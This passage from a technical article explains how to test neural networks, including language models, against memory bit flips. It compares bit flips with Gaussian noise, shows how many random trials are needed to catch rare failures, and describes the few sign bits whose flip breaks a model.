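At a bit-flip rate of 1%, the neuron's error is Gaussian for practical purposes, and noise is a good substitute for the flips. At 0.01%, noise is no longer a good substitute. Two-thirds of neurons have no sign-bit flip, and their typical error is half what the matching Gaussian would give. Most of the others have at least one error of 128 steps. At one in a million, 97% of neurons have no flipped bits, and the kurtosis of the error is about 150.

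As a rough rule, the kurtosis is within 0.1 of the Gaussian value if the number of inputs times p is above 6. The number of inputs here includes only those that contribute noticeably to the sum. Inputs of zero contribute nothing, and one very large input can outweigh all the rest. For example, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a layer of the small language model OPT-125M in which one input is near 6 while its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2 of zero.

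Errors also spread and mix as they pass through later layers. Huang and colleagues repeatedly flipped a random bit in one of the values entering the second convolutional layer of LeNet, a small image classifier. The errors of a neuron in each later layer fitted a Gaussian well. The errors in the layer where the fault landed did not fit a Gaussian well, because the fault's effect had not yet spread.

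The team used this to predict accuracy from the size of the output error alone. For a single image run 10,000 times with random faults, a formula that assumed Gaussian errors came close to the simulated accuracy. Over 10,000 different images it was less accurate, because it did not account for some images being easier to misclassify than others. A curve fitted to four simulated points was more accurate. These results support modelling faults as Gaussian noise in a neuron's output more than as Gaussian noise on the weights. They also describe one neuron at a time, and when a single flip disturbs a whole layer, the errors of its neurons are not independent.

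### Floating-point weights

The conversion does not work for floating-point weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, giving about 3.4 × 10³⁶. In float16, which has only five exponent bits, the same flip multiplies 0.01 by 2¹⁶, giving about 655.

Suppose a 32-bit ResNet-18 is stored in memory with a bit error rate of one in a billion. About two-thirds of trials flip no bits, and only about one trial in 85 flips a top exponent bit. Those rare flips account for nearly all of the variance in the weight errors. For a weight of 0.01, Gaussian noise with the same variance has a standard deviation of about 10³². Testing with this noise would make the network fail in every trial, although the actual bit errors rarely do.

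The mismatch is smaller in float16, but it remains. At one error per million bits, the matching noise for a weight of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.66, which is 66 times the weight.

For some weights, the variance doesn't exist. If a 32-bit weight is exactly 1, flipping its top exponent bit gives infinity, and for other values between 1 and 2 it gives NaN. Bacellar and colleagues have to leave infinities and NaNs out of their floating-point formula to get a finite answer, so the formula omits some of the worst outcomes.

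A tester can do better by treating the parts of the number separately. A mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half its value. Together, random mantissa flips produce a change with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.6 times √p times the weight, where p is the probability that each bit flips, so noise proportional to each weight approximates the size of these changes fairly well. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) similarly uses proportional noise with a log-uniform distribution (one in which each factor-of-ten range is equally likely) to approximate random mantissa flips.

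Testing faults in the exponent requires actual bit flips rather than noise. As long as the exponent's top bit stays 0, flipping any combination of its other bits keeps a weight's magnitude below 2. The worst single flip among those lower bits changes a weight of 0.01 to 0.16.

Fault-injection experiments on language models also show that the effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit is flipped. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports the effects of flipping bits in the 16-bit inputs to matrix multiplications during the training of a 60-million-parameter model. Flips in the mantissa and sign had no measurable effect. Flips in the two lowest exponent bits raised the final loss, and flips in the three highest made it NaN.

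Chai and colleagues injected 500 faults at each of several bit positions in GPU instructions, and they too found low-order bits almost harmless. The most sensitive positions were bits 30 and 31, the top exponent bit and the sign bit of a 32-bit float. Both experiments concern values inside a computation instead of stored weights, and they disagree about the sign bit. But neither supports using one standard deviation to represent a random flip.

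### One noise level or many

The formula for integers depends on the largest weight in the layer, so each layer gets its own noise level. Many noise tests instead use one standard deviation for the whole network, which is right only if the memory format also uses one step size for the whole network.

Stutz and colleagues compared these two formats on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, the classifier got 5.5% of the test images wrong with a separate step for each layer, and 86% wrong with a single step set by the largest weight in the network. Guessing would get about 90% wrong. Without bit errors, the two versions were almost equally accurate.

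Layers differ widely in the range of their weights. Suppose the largest weight is 1 in one layer and 0.1 in another. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, giving each layer its own quantization step produces noise levels of 0.026 and 0.0026. A shared step produces 0.026 in both, which is 26% of the largest weight in the second layer. A tester who adds equal noise to every layer is in effect simulating the shared step, and could reject a network that would do well in the format its owners use.

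Some formats use separate steps for smaller groups of weights. *SANAI* (2026), a method for protecting weights against bit flips, uses one step for each output channel. The noise in each channel should then depend on that channel's largest weight.

Finer steps also create more stored numbers that can go wrong. Each step is usually stored in floating point, and an error in it rescales every weight that uses it. Bacellar and colleagues point out that a random flip rarely hits a layer's shared step, because the weights occupy far more memory. A hit is more likely when each channel has its own step. A layer with 512 channels then has 512 steps, which take up 16,384 bits at 32 bits each. At p = 0.0001, an average of 1.6 of those bits flip per trial, and in about 5% of trials at least one step has its top exponent bit flipped. Adding noise only to the weights leaves out these errors, so a tester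 has to either flip bits in the steps too or say that the test assumes the steps are protected.

Scaling noise by filter (the weights that feed one channel of an image network) is also popular in work unrelated to hardware. Li, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation*, added Gaussian noise during training to make classifiers more accurate on new images. They set the noise in each filter according to the filter's L2 norm.

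When this rule is used for a fault test, the number of weights in each filter matters. A filter with 4,608 weights has a norm nearly three times that of a filter with 576 weights of the same typical size, so a standard deviation proportional to the norm gives each of its weights nearly three times as much noise. The error from a bit flip does not grow with the number of weights in this way, and the filter's largest weight is a better basis for setting the noise to imitate bit flips.

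### How rescaling can fake robustness

Li and colleagues had good reason to scale their noise, because many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel's outputs to a standard spread. Multiplying the weights before this step by ten doesn't change the network's predictions, because the normalization divides the ten out once its stored statistics match.

If weights with a typical size of 0.05 are rescaled tenfold without changing the network's behaviour, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 falls from 20% of a typical weight to 2%. The network will then look far more robust in the test. But if the weights are stored as 8-bit integers with a fitted step, the network is exactly as vulnerable to bit flips as before, because the largest weight, the step and the errors have all grown tenfold.

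Networks trained under additive noise tend to learn larger weights on their own, as the earlier work on analog chips showed. Comparisons between two networks at the same fixed noise level are therefore suspect unless their weights have similar sizes. Making the noise proportional to the largest or typical weight removes the advantage of having larger weights.

Stutz and colleagues tested the effect of weight scale with real bit errors. A network made robust by limiting its weights during training stayed robust when they enlarged its weights to the range of an ordinary network. Shrinking the ordinary network's weights to the smaller range did not make that network robust.

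### Flip errors as additive noise

Rescaling can bring a real benefit when the number format doesn't adapt to the weights. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, proposed multiplying each layer's weights by a constant c before storing them and dividing by c after reading them back. They suggested that this works because bit-flip errors behave like additive noise. If memory adds an error e to the stored value cw, the recovered weight is

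(cw + e) / c = w + e/c

so the error shrinks by a factor of c. The best c in their experiments was the largest one that kept every scaled weight within a safe range.

The analogy holds well for integers and other fixed-point numbers. Flipping a given bit changes every weight by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the stored bit. The 8-bit format in this paper always covers −2 to about 1.98, so flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 2, even in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5. Multiplying that layer's weights by almost 4 before storage cuts the error to about 0.5 on the layer's original scale. At a bit error rate of 0.0001, scaling raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 54 percentage points to 68.8%, compared with 72.3% without faults.

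That is a large gain for very little work. It comes from stretching each layer to fill a fixed range, which has the same effect as giving each layer its own quantization step. A network whose steps are already fitted to each layer, like the 8-bit networks discussed so far, gains little from it.

The analogy is much weaker for floating-point numbers. Doubling a floating-point weight also doubles the error from a mantissa or sign flip, so dividing by two afterwards restores the original error. Scaling can help only with exponent flips. The weight 0.01 has zeros among its lower exponent bits, and flipping one of them can turn it into 0.16, an error of 0.15. Multiplied by 128, the weight becomes 1.28, whose lower exponent bits are all 1. Flipping any of these bits makes the number smaller, so after division the error can't exceed 0.01. This protection comes from the bit pattern of numbers between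 1 and 2 and is unrelated to additive noise.

Scaling also depends on keeping the top exponent bit at 0. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assumed that error correction or some other method protects that bit, and they limited the scaled weights to values between −2 and 2. This limit is easy to meet, since only two weights in the four image classifiers they used were originally outside it. Under these conditions, scaling improved the accuracy of the 32-bit networks by an average of 42 percentage points at a bit error rate of 0.001.

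Accuracy fell sharply when the weights were scaled beyond 2. A stored value of 2 has a top exponent bit of 1 and zeros below it, and flipping any of the next three bits multiplies the value by at least 65,536. These errors are very different from additive noise because their size jumps when a weight crosses a threshold.

### Comparing noise with the weights

A signal-to-noise ratio avoids the problem of scale because it divides the size of the weights by the size of the errors. Stutz and colleagues measured it in decibels:

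ratio = 10 × log₁₀(average w² / average squared error)

Each 10-decibel increase in the ratio means the squared error is ten times smaller, and a ratio of zero means the errors are as large as the weights. Rounding to 8 bits gave a ratio of about 33.6 decibels, so the typical rounding error was about 2% of the typical weight. Random bit errors at a rate of 1% gave a ratio of −0.65 decibels, so the errors were slightly larger than the weights.

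The variance formula explains the gap between these two figures. Rounding errors spread evenly over one step have a variance of D²/12. At p = 1%, bit flips have a variance of 216 D², about 2,600 times as much, or 34.1 decibels more. The measured gap was 34.25 decibels. This close match is good evidence that the conversion gets the average size of the errors right.

The effect of a given ratio on accuracy is harder to predict. The figures below come from the same team's supplementary tests on CIFAR-10, with networks rounded to 8 bits after training.

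| Bit error rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| none (rounding only) | 33.6 dB | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 19.2 dB | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 9.3 dB | 5.5% |
| 1% | −0.7 dB | 30.6% |

The network still classified most images correctly when the errors were as large as the weights. Independent errors partly cancel in each neuron's sum, whereas the trained weights work together. The sign of the ratio doesn't reliably indicate whether the network will work.

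Errors of the same size can also damage two networks very differently. Stutz and colleagues compared signed and unsigned integers in a format whose range need not be centred on zero. The place values in both codes have the same magnitudes, so at any bit error rate the formula gives them the same variance in steps, and their mean errors are almost equal too. At a bit error rate of 0.5%, the network with signed integers got 40.8% of the images wrong, while the one with unsigned integers got 17.0% wrong. The team trained the two networks separately, which may explain part of the difference. But a tester who converted the bit error rate into Gaussian noise would have used almost the same noise for both networks, and might have missed whatever caused the difference.

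The conversion is therefore worth checking on the network itself, by running one batch of trials with bit flips and another with Gaussian noise of the same variance. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* includes similar comparisons of several noise distributions at equal variance, to separate the effect of a distribution's shape from the effect of the size of the noise. If the two batches give different results and the integer format is known, the tester can keep the bit flips, which take only slightly more code.

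The formula can also convert the noise level in someone else's test into a bit error rate. Suppose a network tolerates Gaussian noise equal to 3% of the largest weight in each layer. In 8-bit memory, that corresponds to a bit error rate of (0.03/1.16)², or about 0.0007. But by the rule of thumb above, flips at that rate give a neuron a nearly Gaussian error only if it has at least about 9,000 inputs of similar size, and most layers in image classifiers are much narrower.

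## Running enough random trials

Even with noise of the right kind and size, a test can be misleading if it has too few random trials. Some networks work almost normally under most faults but fail badly under a few, so a test with few trials will often miss the harmful ones.

### The procedure

A random test of stored weights runs as follows:

1. Fix the fault model and list the tensors (blocks of numbers, such as one layer's weights) that it may change.
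2. Measure the network's score without faults, under otherwise identical settings.
3. Draw one fault, or one set of faults, from a recorded random seed.
4. Keep that draw in place while the network works through the whole test set, and record the score.
5. Restore the original weights, draw again and repeat.
6. Report how the scores are distributed, including the failure rate and the worst score, as well as their mean.

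The result covers only the tensors that were tested. In *Rotated Robustness*, for instance, Liu and Chen flip bits only in the integer weights of a language model's linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the products. They leave out the word embeddings, the normalization parameters and the quantization steps, so their failure rates don't include faults in those numbers.

The fault-free run needs care because a language model's output can change for harmless reasons. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped bits in Qwen3-8B's KV cache, the memory where a language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read. On a set of Python programming problems, a flip changed 13% of the answers that had been correct, but grouping the requests into different batches without a flip changed 11%. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore kept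 the batches the same before and after each flip, and checked that two passes without a flip gave identical outputs. Training results also vary between fault-free runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during training, reports differences of up to 1%, so a smaller change can't confidently be blamed on a fault.

As with the simulated analog chips, using the same noise draw for a whole run preserves the differences between chips. If 5% of draws make a model fail, 5% of the runs fail, whereas redrawing the noise for every question would lower every run's score slightly.

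Recording the seed lets the tester recreate a bad draw later and find out which flips did the damage.

### The OPT-125M experiment

Liu and Chen ran this kind of test on OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. They flipped each eligible bit with a probability of 0.0003 and repeated this with 500 seeds. The model has about 85 million eligible weights, so each draw flipped roughly 204,000 bits.

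They scored the model by its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text. OPT-125M normally scores about 25, which means it is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. In most draws, its perplexity stayed close to 25 despite the 204,000 flipped bits. In 26 draws, or 5.2%, it went above 100, the threshold Liu and Chen had set for a catastrophic failure. The worst draw reached 6,442.

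To find the cause, they took representative bad draws, repeatedly narrowed down the set of flipped bits, and then flipped the remaining candidates one at a time in an otherwise intact model. (If each step halves the set, 204,000 flips take about 18 steps.) Some of these draws contained a bit that could cause the collapse on its own. Flipping the sign bit of one weight in an early layer raised the perplexity from 25 to about 2,480.

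The traced faults all affected weights attached to the same input, channel 706. Write xⱼ for the value arriving on input channel j. If a fault changes the weight that connects this channel to output yₖ by ΔWⱼₖ, that output changes by

Δyₖ = xⱼ ΔWⱼₖ

so the input multiplies the error. Channel 706 is the unusually active input mentioned earlier, which reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. If a sign-bit flip moves a weight by 0.1, the output moves by 0.6 when the weight is on channel 706, and by at most 0.02 when it is on one of those neighbours. Later layers then receive the larger error.

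Liu and Chen also verified single critical bits in two larger models. Flipping one bit raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6 to 428,000, and flipping another raised Llama-2-7B's from 5 to about 21,800. Both were sign bits of weights on the most active input channel of their layer.

An active channel is probably only part of the explanation. The layer in OPT-125M has 3,072 weights on channel 706, so at a bit error rate of 0.0003 at least one of their sign bits flips in about 60% of draws, yet only 5.2% of draws failed. Most sign flips on that channel therefore don't cause a failure, and the outcome must also depend on which output receives the error and what the later layers do with it. Liu and Chen traced only some of the 26 failures, so it isn't known how many had the same cause.

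They then ran 1,000 draws on each of four other models at the same bit error rate.

| Model | Average flips per draw | Failures in 1,000 draws | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models are almost the same size and received almost the same number of flips, but one failed 34 times as often. Neither a model's size nor its bit error rate is enough to predict its failure rate.

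The threshold of 100 is also looser for some models than for others. It is four times the normal perplexity of OPT-125M but 16 times that of Qwen2.5-7B, so a draw that raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity to nine times its normal value would still count as a success.

### How many draws are enough

If a fraction q of all possible draws would wreck the network, the chance that n independent draws contain no failure is

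(1 − q)ⁿ

For OPT-125M, the failure rate q is about 0.052 per draw. Five draws produce no failures 77% of the time, and 20 draws produce none 34% of the time. A tester needs 57 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failure rate is 0.1%, as measured for Llama-2-7B, the tester needs 2,995 draws for the same chance.

The measured failure rate is uncertain. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If k of n draws fail, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For 26 failures in 500 draws, the interval runs from 3.4% to 7.5%.

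For one failure in 1,000 draws, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, a factor of more than 200. The data in the table above are therefore too few to rank the three models that failed once or twice. Qwen2.5-7B clearly fails more often than those three, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.7%.

When no draw fails, the tester usually wants only an upper limit, and the calculation becomes simple. The limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5%:

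(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, the left side is close to e^(−qn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It overestimates q when n is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Draws | Chance of missing a 5.2% failure rate | 95% upper limit if no draw fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 20 | 34% | 14% |
| 57 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
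| 100 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.30% |

Five noise draws without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%, which isn't enough to call a network robust. The rotation defence that Liu and Chen propose had no failures in 1,000 draws on each of four models. They warn that this doesn't mean zero risk, and by the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% for each model.

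All of these formulas assume independent draws. Running one corrupted network on 10,000 questions gives only one draw, however precisely it measures that network's accuracy. Yamamoto and Matsuura faced this problem because they reused the same 30 randomly chosen locations for every question. Some locations and some questions are more sensitive than others, so results that share a location or a question tend to agree. To account for this, they repeatedly resampled whole locations and whole questions at random and measured how much the result changed.

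The initial experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, covered 2,760 combinations of a location and a question that the model had answered correctly. When a flip changed one of these answers, the new answer was wrong 73% of the time. But all the wrong answers came from two questions, and the 95% interval was 0 to 100%. With 2,160 new questions and the same 30 locations, the estimate became 59% and the interval narrowed to between 40% and 76%. More flips on the original questions would have done little to narrow it.

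### Looking for a few bits among billions

The failure rates allow a rough estimate of how rare critical bits are. Suppose that each failure comes from one critical bit acting alone. If a model has K such bits, and each flips with probability p, then

failure rate ≈ 1 − e^(−Kp)

With p at 0.0003, the 5.2% rate for OPT-125M implies about 180 critical bits, or one in 3.8 million. The 3.4% rate for Qwen2.5-7B implies about 115 critical bits among 52 billion, or one in 450 million. These counts are approximate because flips can also do damage in combination.

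A tester who flips one random bit at a time would need about 11 million trials on OPT-125M, and about 1.4 billion on Qwen2.5-7B, for a 95% chance of hitting a critical bit. Liu and Chen's test found failures much sooner because each draw tested a huge number of bits at once.

The same formula shows that a failure rate applies only to the bit error rate at which it was measured. At an error rate of one in a million, the 180 critical bits in OPT-125M would cause a failure in about one draw in 5,600. An engineer who tests at a high error rate to save time has to convert the result before applying it to real hardware, and the accuracy of that conversion depends on the assumption that critical bits act alone.

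Stratified sampling finds rare failures more efficiently. The tester divides the possible faults into groups that are likely to behave alike, then samples the risky groups more heavily. To get the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of all faults and adds up the results. Without this weighting, the heavier sampling of risky groups would inflate the estimate. Suppose 1% of faults belong to a risky group, half of the faults in that group cause a failure, and all faults outside it are harmless. The true failure rate is 0.5%, but a tester who spends half of the trials on the risky group and doesn't weight the results would estimate 25%.

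*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) applied this to single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers. Earlier statistical methods divided faults by layer and bit position. TreeFI also divides them by the value being corrupted, because flipping the same bit can shrink one number and make another enormous. For each layer and bit position, a simple algorithm called a regression tree splits the values into ranges, so that values in the same range change by similar amounts when the bit flips. This step doesn't require running the network.

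TreeFI then gives each range a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change. If W is the share of values that fall in the range, the number of injected faults is proportional to

W × √(r(1 − r))

The square root is largest when r is one half, so more trials go to common ranges where the effect of a flip is hard to predict. Few go to ranges where a flip almost certainly does nothing or almost certainly does serious damage.

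Bires and colleagues aimed to estimate failure rates to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. They counted a fault as a failure if it changed the network's predicted class. For activations (the values a layer computes) in ResNet8, a very small image classifier, they compared the estimates with an exhaustive test of 9.4 million faults. Their method, TreeFI, needed 34,934 fault injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable layers and bits as the exhaustive test, and its average error was lower than the earlier method's.

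The savings were smaller for weights, whose values vary less.

| Network | Injections into weights, earlier method | Injections into weights, TreeFI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 | 79,426 |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 62,063 |
| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 | 48,465 |

On average, TreeFI used 11 times fewer injections into weights and 45 times fewer into activations. For weights, Bires and colleagues could compare TreeFI's estimates only with those of other sampling methods, and the average difference was less than 0.05 percentage points.

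These savings are large if the goal is to estimate the average failure rate of each layer and bit position. But with a margin of error of one percentage point, a test can't distinguish one critical bit in 450 million from none. TreeFI also groups weights by their stored value, but in OPT-125M the damage depended on the input that multiplied the weight. Testers of 8-bit language models would do better to group bits by position and by the activity of the input channel.

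The three critical bits that Liu and Chen verified were all sign bits in the most active 0.3% of channels in their layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, sign bits on such channels make up about 20 million of the 52 billion eligible bits. If all 115 critical bits were among them, a tester flipping one bit at a time would need about 500,000 trials to find one, compared with 1.4 billion under uniform sampling. Three examples are too few to justify ignoring the other bits, so the tester would still have to sample them. An attacker doesn't need an unbiased estimate and can search for critical bits directly.

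### Which bits, layers and stages matter

Several recent studies have systematically injected faults into language models. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), Huang, Di and Li tested three models on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per trial in either a weight or a computed value. Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers used by individual GPU instructions. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, by a team at AMD, covers computed values in 16 models, five of which generate text.

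| Study | Language models | Fault | Trials | Main measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | six, 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters | flips in GPU registers | 3,000 to 5,000 per model in most experiments | crash or any changed token |
| Huang, Di and Li | three, 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters | one flip in a weight or computed value | 10 per test question | wrong answer |
| AMD team | five, 355 million to 8 billion parameters | flips or noise in computed values | 10 text passages per main setting | higher perplexity |
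| Yamamoto and Matsuura | one, 8 billion parameters | one flip in a cached value | 30 locations for each of two bits | correct answer turned wrong |

The studies agree most closely that the damage depends on which bit is flipped. The AMD team flipped one chosen bit position in 1% of the targeted 16-bit values in Llama-3 8B. Flipping bit 11, a low exponent bit, raised perplexity from its normal 6.64 to 7.01, while flipping bit 12 raised it to 98.6. In the experiment by Chai and colleagues described earlier, flipping the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output in about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits.

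One bit position can account for most of the average loss from random flips. Huang, Di and Li flipped bits in values that Phi-3.5-mini computed while reading its prompt, then scored the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random flips lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, from 84.0% to 82.7%, while flipping only the top exponent bit lowered it by 21 points, to 62.8%. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, and 21 divided by 16 is 1.3, so that bit alone is enough to account for the average loss.

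There is less agreement about which layers are most vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the output head, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible token, was the most vulnerable component in all six models. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the faults that altered the head's output also caused an error in the model's output. The figure was roughly 3–6% for the attention and feed-forward parts, and generally below 2% for normalization. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the first layer was much more vulnerable than the rest.

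Huang, Di and Li found the opposite pattern when they corrupted values during the computation of the first output token. Accuracy was stable for faults in early and middle layers and fell for faults in the last three or four. They attribute this to the many later layers an early error passes through, which can partly correct it, whereas an error near the end goes almost directly into the answer. The difference was small, though. On a set of science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 81–82% with faults in its first 29 layers and about 80% with faults in its last three.

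These results differ in the type of fault, the measure of harm, and the amount of data per layer. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so Chai and colleagues' 5,000 faults left only about 140 per layer, too few for a precise rate. The critical weights that Liu and Chen isolated were all in early layers. A corrupted weight affects every token, so its error is harder to recover from than a momentary error in one computed value.

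The AMD team added Gaussian noise of equal strength to one layer at a time in Llama-3 8B. Perplexity rose 12.5-fold for the least sensitive layer and about 175,000-fold for the most sensitive. In Falcon-7B, the increase ranged from 1.05-fold to 190-fold. A general rule about early or late layers can't replace measuring each layer of the model being tested.

The timing of a fault also matters. Huang, Di and Li divided a model's work into reading the prompt, producing the first token and producing the remaining tokens. Faults in computed values lowered average BoolQ accuracy across the three models from 83.7% to 82.8% when they occurred during prompt reading, and to 79.5% when they occurred during production of the first token. Faults during the remaining tokens didn't change accuracy, because the first token is the answer.

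Weight faults did more harm than computation faults when the model had to write a long answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, average accuracy was 42.4% without faults. Corrupting a computed value while the model read the prompt lowered it to 40.2%, and corrupting a weight lowered it to 38.2%. The corrupted weight stayed in use for the rest of the answer.

Direct faults in the KV cache were milder, lowering accuracy on the science questions by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, also tolerated weight faults better, because many of the faults landed in subnetworks that the model wasn't using.

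### Scores that hide the damage

A mean can hide the failures that a random test is meant to find. If a model scores 70% on a four-choice test and 5.2% of draws reduce it to guessing, at 25%, its mean accuracy falls by only 2.3 points. A model that lost 2.3 points in every draw would have the same mean but would never fail badly. Mean perplexity has the reverse problem, since the single worst OPT-125M draw raised the average over 500 draws by about 13. Reporting the median, the worst 1% of draws and the failure rate distinguishes these cases.

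Huang, Di and Li injected ten separate faults for each test question and reported the mean accuracy. This is a reasonable way to estimate the average effect of a random flip, but it doesn't measure how many faulty copies of a model would be unusable, because no single fault stays in place for the whole test.

Multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage even when the tester reports every draw. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used existing search methods to pick bits, then flipped them one at a time. One method picked 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, and 61 of those flips raised the model's perplexity from its normal 8.4 to 1,000 or more, at which point it can't write usable text. But only one of the 64 flips halved its accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions.

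The guessing floor explains much of this. The intact model got 47.1% of the questions right, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would reduce its score by only 47%, just short of half. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so it had further to fall, and 62 of the method's 64 flips at least halved its accuracy.

The scoring method probably hid damage too. For 60 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B, the damaged model's top-ranked token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. Accuracy could stay as high as it did only if the scoring compared just those four letters and ignored any tokens ranked above them.

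A broken model can even keep most of its score. With another search method, at least 14 flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half of the questions while lowering its accuracy by less than 10% of its original value. The repeated answer was most often A. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the pattern of answers as well as accuracy. Combining a multiple-choice test with perplexity or a writing task would also have exposed most of these failures.

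Faults are hard to detect in weak models for the same reason. Huang, Di and Li found that faults had little measurable effect on multilingual tasks where the models were already close to guessing, so a small drop on such a task is poor evidence of robustness.

Counting every changed output has the opposite fault, because many changes are harmless. When Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the highest mantissa bit of a cached value, only 2.3% of the changed programs stopped working. On trivia questions, changes were much rarer, but 59% of them made the answer wrong. Counting any different token, as Chai and colleagues do for silent corruption, would make the programming task look worse affected, even though each change there was much less likely to do harm.

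The choice of test questions can also bias the result. Yamamoto and Matsuura asked the model each question 16 times without faults, with some randomness in its answers. In the larger trivia experiment, the questions it sometimes got wrong made up 11% of the total and accounted for all of the harm. For their comparison of tasks, Chai and colleagues chose examples that the models consistently answered correctly, so that any wrong answer would be due to the fault, but this left out the questions on which a fault is most likely to matter. For tasks scored by perplexity or summary quality, they used a single passage of text because each run was slow. Their 4,000 runs per model sampled many faults but very few inputs, so the differences they found between tasks may partly reflect the examples they chose.

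## Comparing noise with the worst change of equal length

Running more random trials improves the estimate of how often a network fails but does very little to find the worst change of the same size. A large network has so many weights that nearly all random changes are almost at right angles to the direction that raises the loss fastest.

### The square root of the number of weights

Let w stand for the trained weights, d for the number of weights, and δ for a change of total (L2) length r. If the change is small, the new loss is approximately

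L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient is g, and g·δ is the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the change in its weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the weights move. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this expansion to compare random changes with the worst ones.

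The gradient term g·δ is largest when the change points exactly along the gradient. It then equals r‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each weight has a total length of almost exactly σ√d, so noise of length r has σ = r/√d. Its gradient term is a sum of independent random numbers gᵢδᵢ, each with variance gᵢ²σ². The variances add up to σ²‖g‖², which makes the typical size of the term

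σ‖g‖ = r‖g‖ / √d

The worst change therefore has √d times the effect of typical noise of the same length. √d is about 3,300 for a network with 11 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18, and about 89,000 for a language model with 8 billion. The noise term is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of all draws slightly lower this part of the loss.

Running more trials hardly narrows the gap. The noise term follows a bell curve, so the largest of 1,000 draws is only about three standard deviations from zero, and the largest of a million is about five. With 11 million weights, a draw would have to be 33 standard deviations from zero to reach 1% of the worst-case value, and the probability of that is roughly 1 in 10²⁴⁰.

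The sudden failures of OPT-125M under random bit flips don't contradict this, because bit flips concentrate their length in a few weights.

### Average and worst curvature

Training pushes the gradient towards zero, so in a well-trained network the curvature term often matters more. The Hessian has d perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. Moving a distance r along a direction with eigenvalue λ adds ½λr² to the loss.

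The worst change follows the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and adds ½λ_max r². Gaussian noise spreads its length evenly over all d directions, so on average it adds ½λ_avg r², where λ_avg is the mean of the d eigenvalues.

Suppose a network has 11 million weights, a gradient of length 1, a largest eigenvalue of 100 and an average eigenvalue of 0.01. A change of length 0.1 then has these effects:

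| Part of the rise in loss | Largest possible | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient term | 0.1 | typically ±0.00003 |
| Curvature term | 0.5 | 0.00005 on average |

A single change can reach both maxima only if the gradient points along the most sharply curved direction. Otherwise the worst total is somewhat below 0.6.

To raise the loss by 0.5 through curvature, noise in this example would need a length of 10, 100 times that of the worst change. In general, the ratio of lengths is √(λ_max/λ_avg). If no eigenvalue is negative, the largest can't exceed their sum, so the ratio can't exceed √d. The ratio is much smaller than √d when the loss curves sharply in many directions.

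As the length r of both changes shrinks, the worst-case gradient term falls in proportion to r, but the average damage from noise falls in proportion to r², so noise looks increasingly harmless compared with the worst change.

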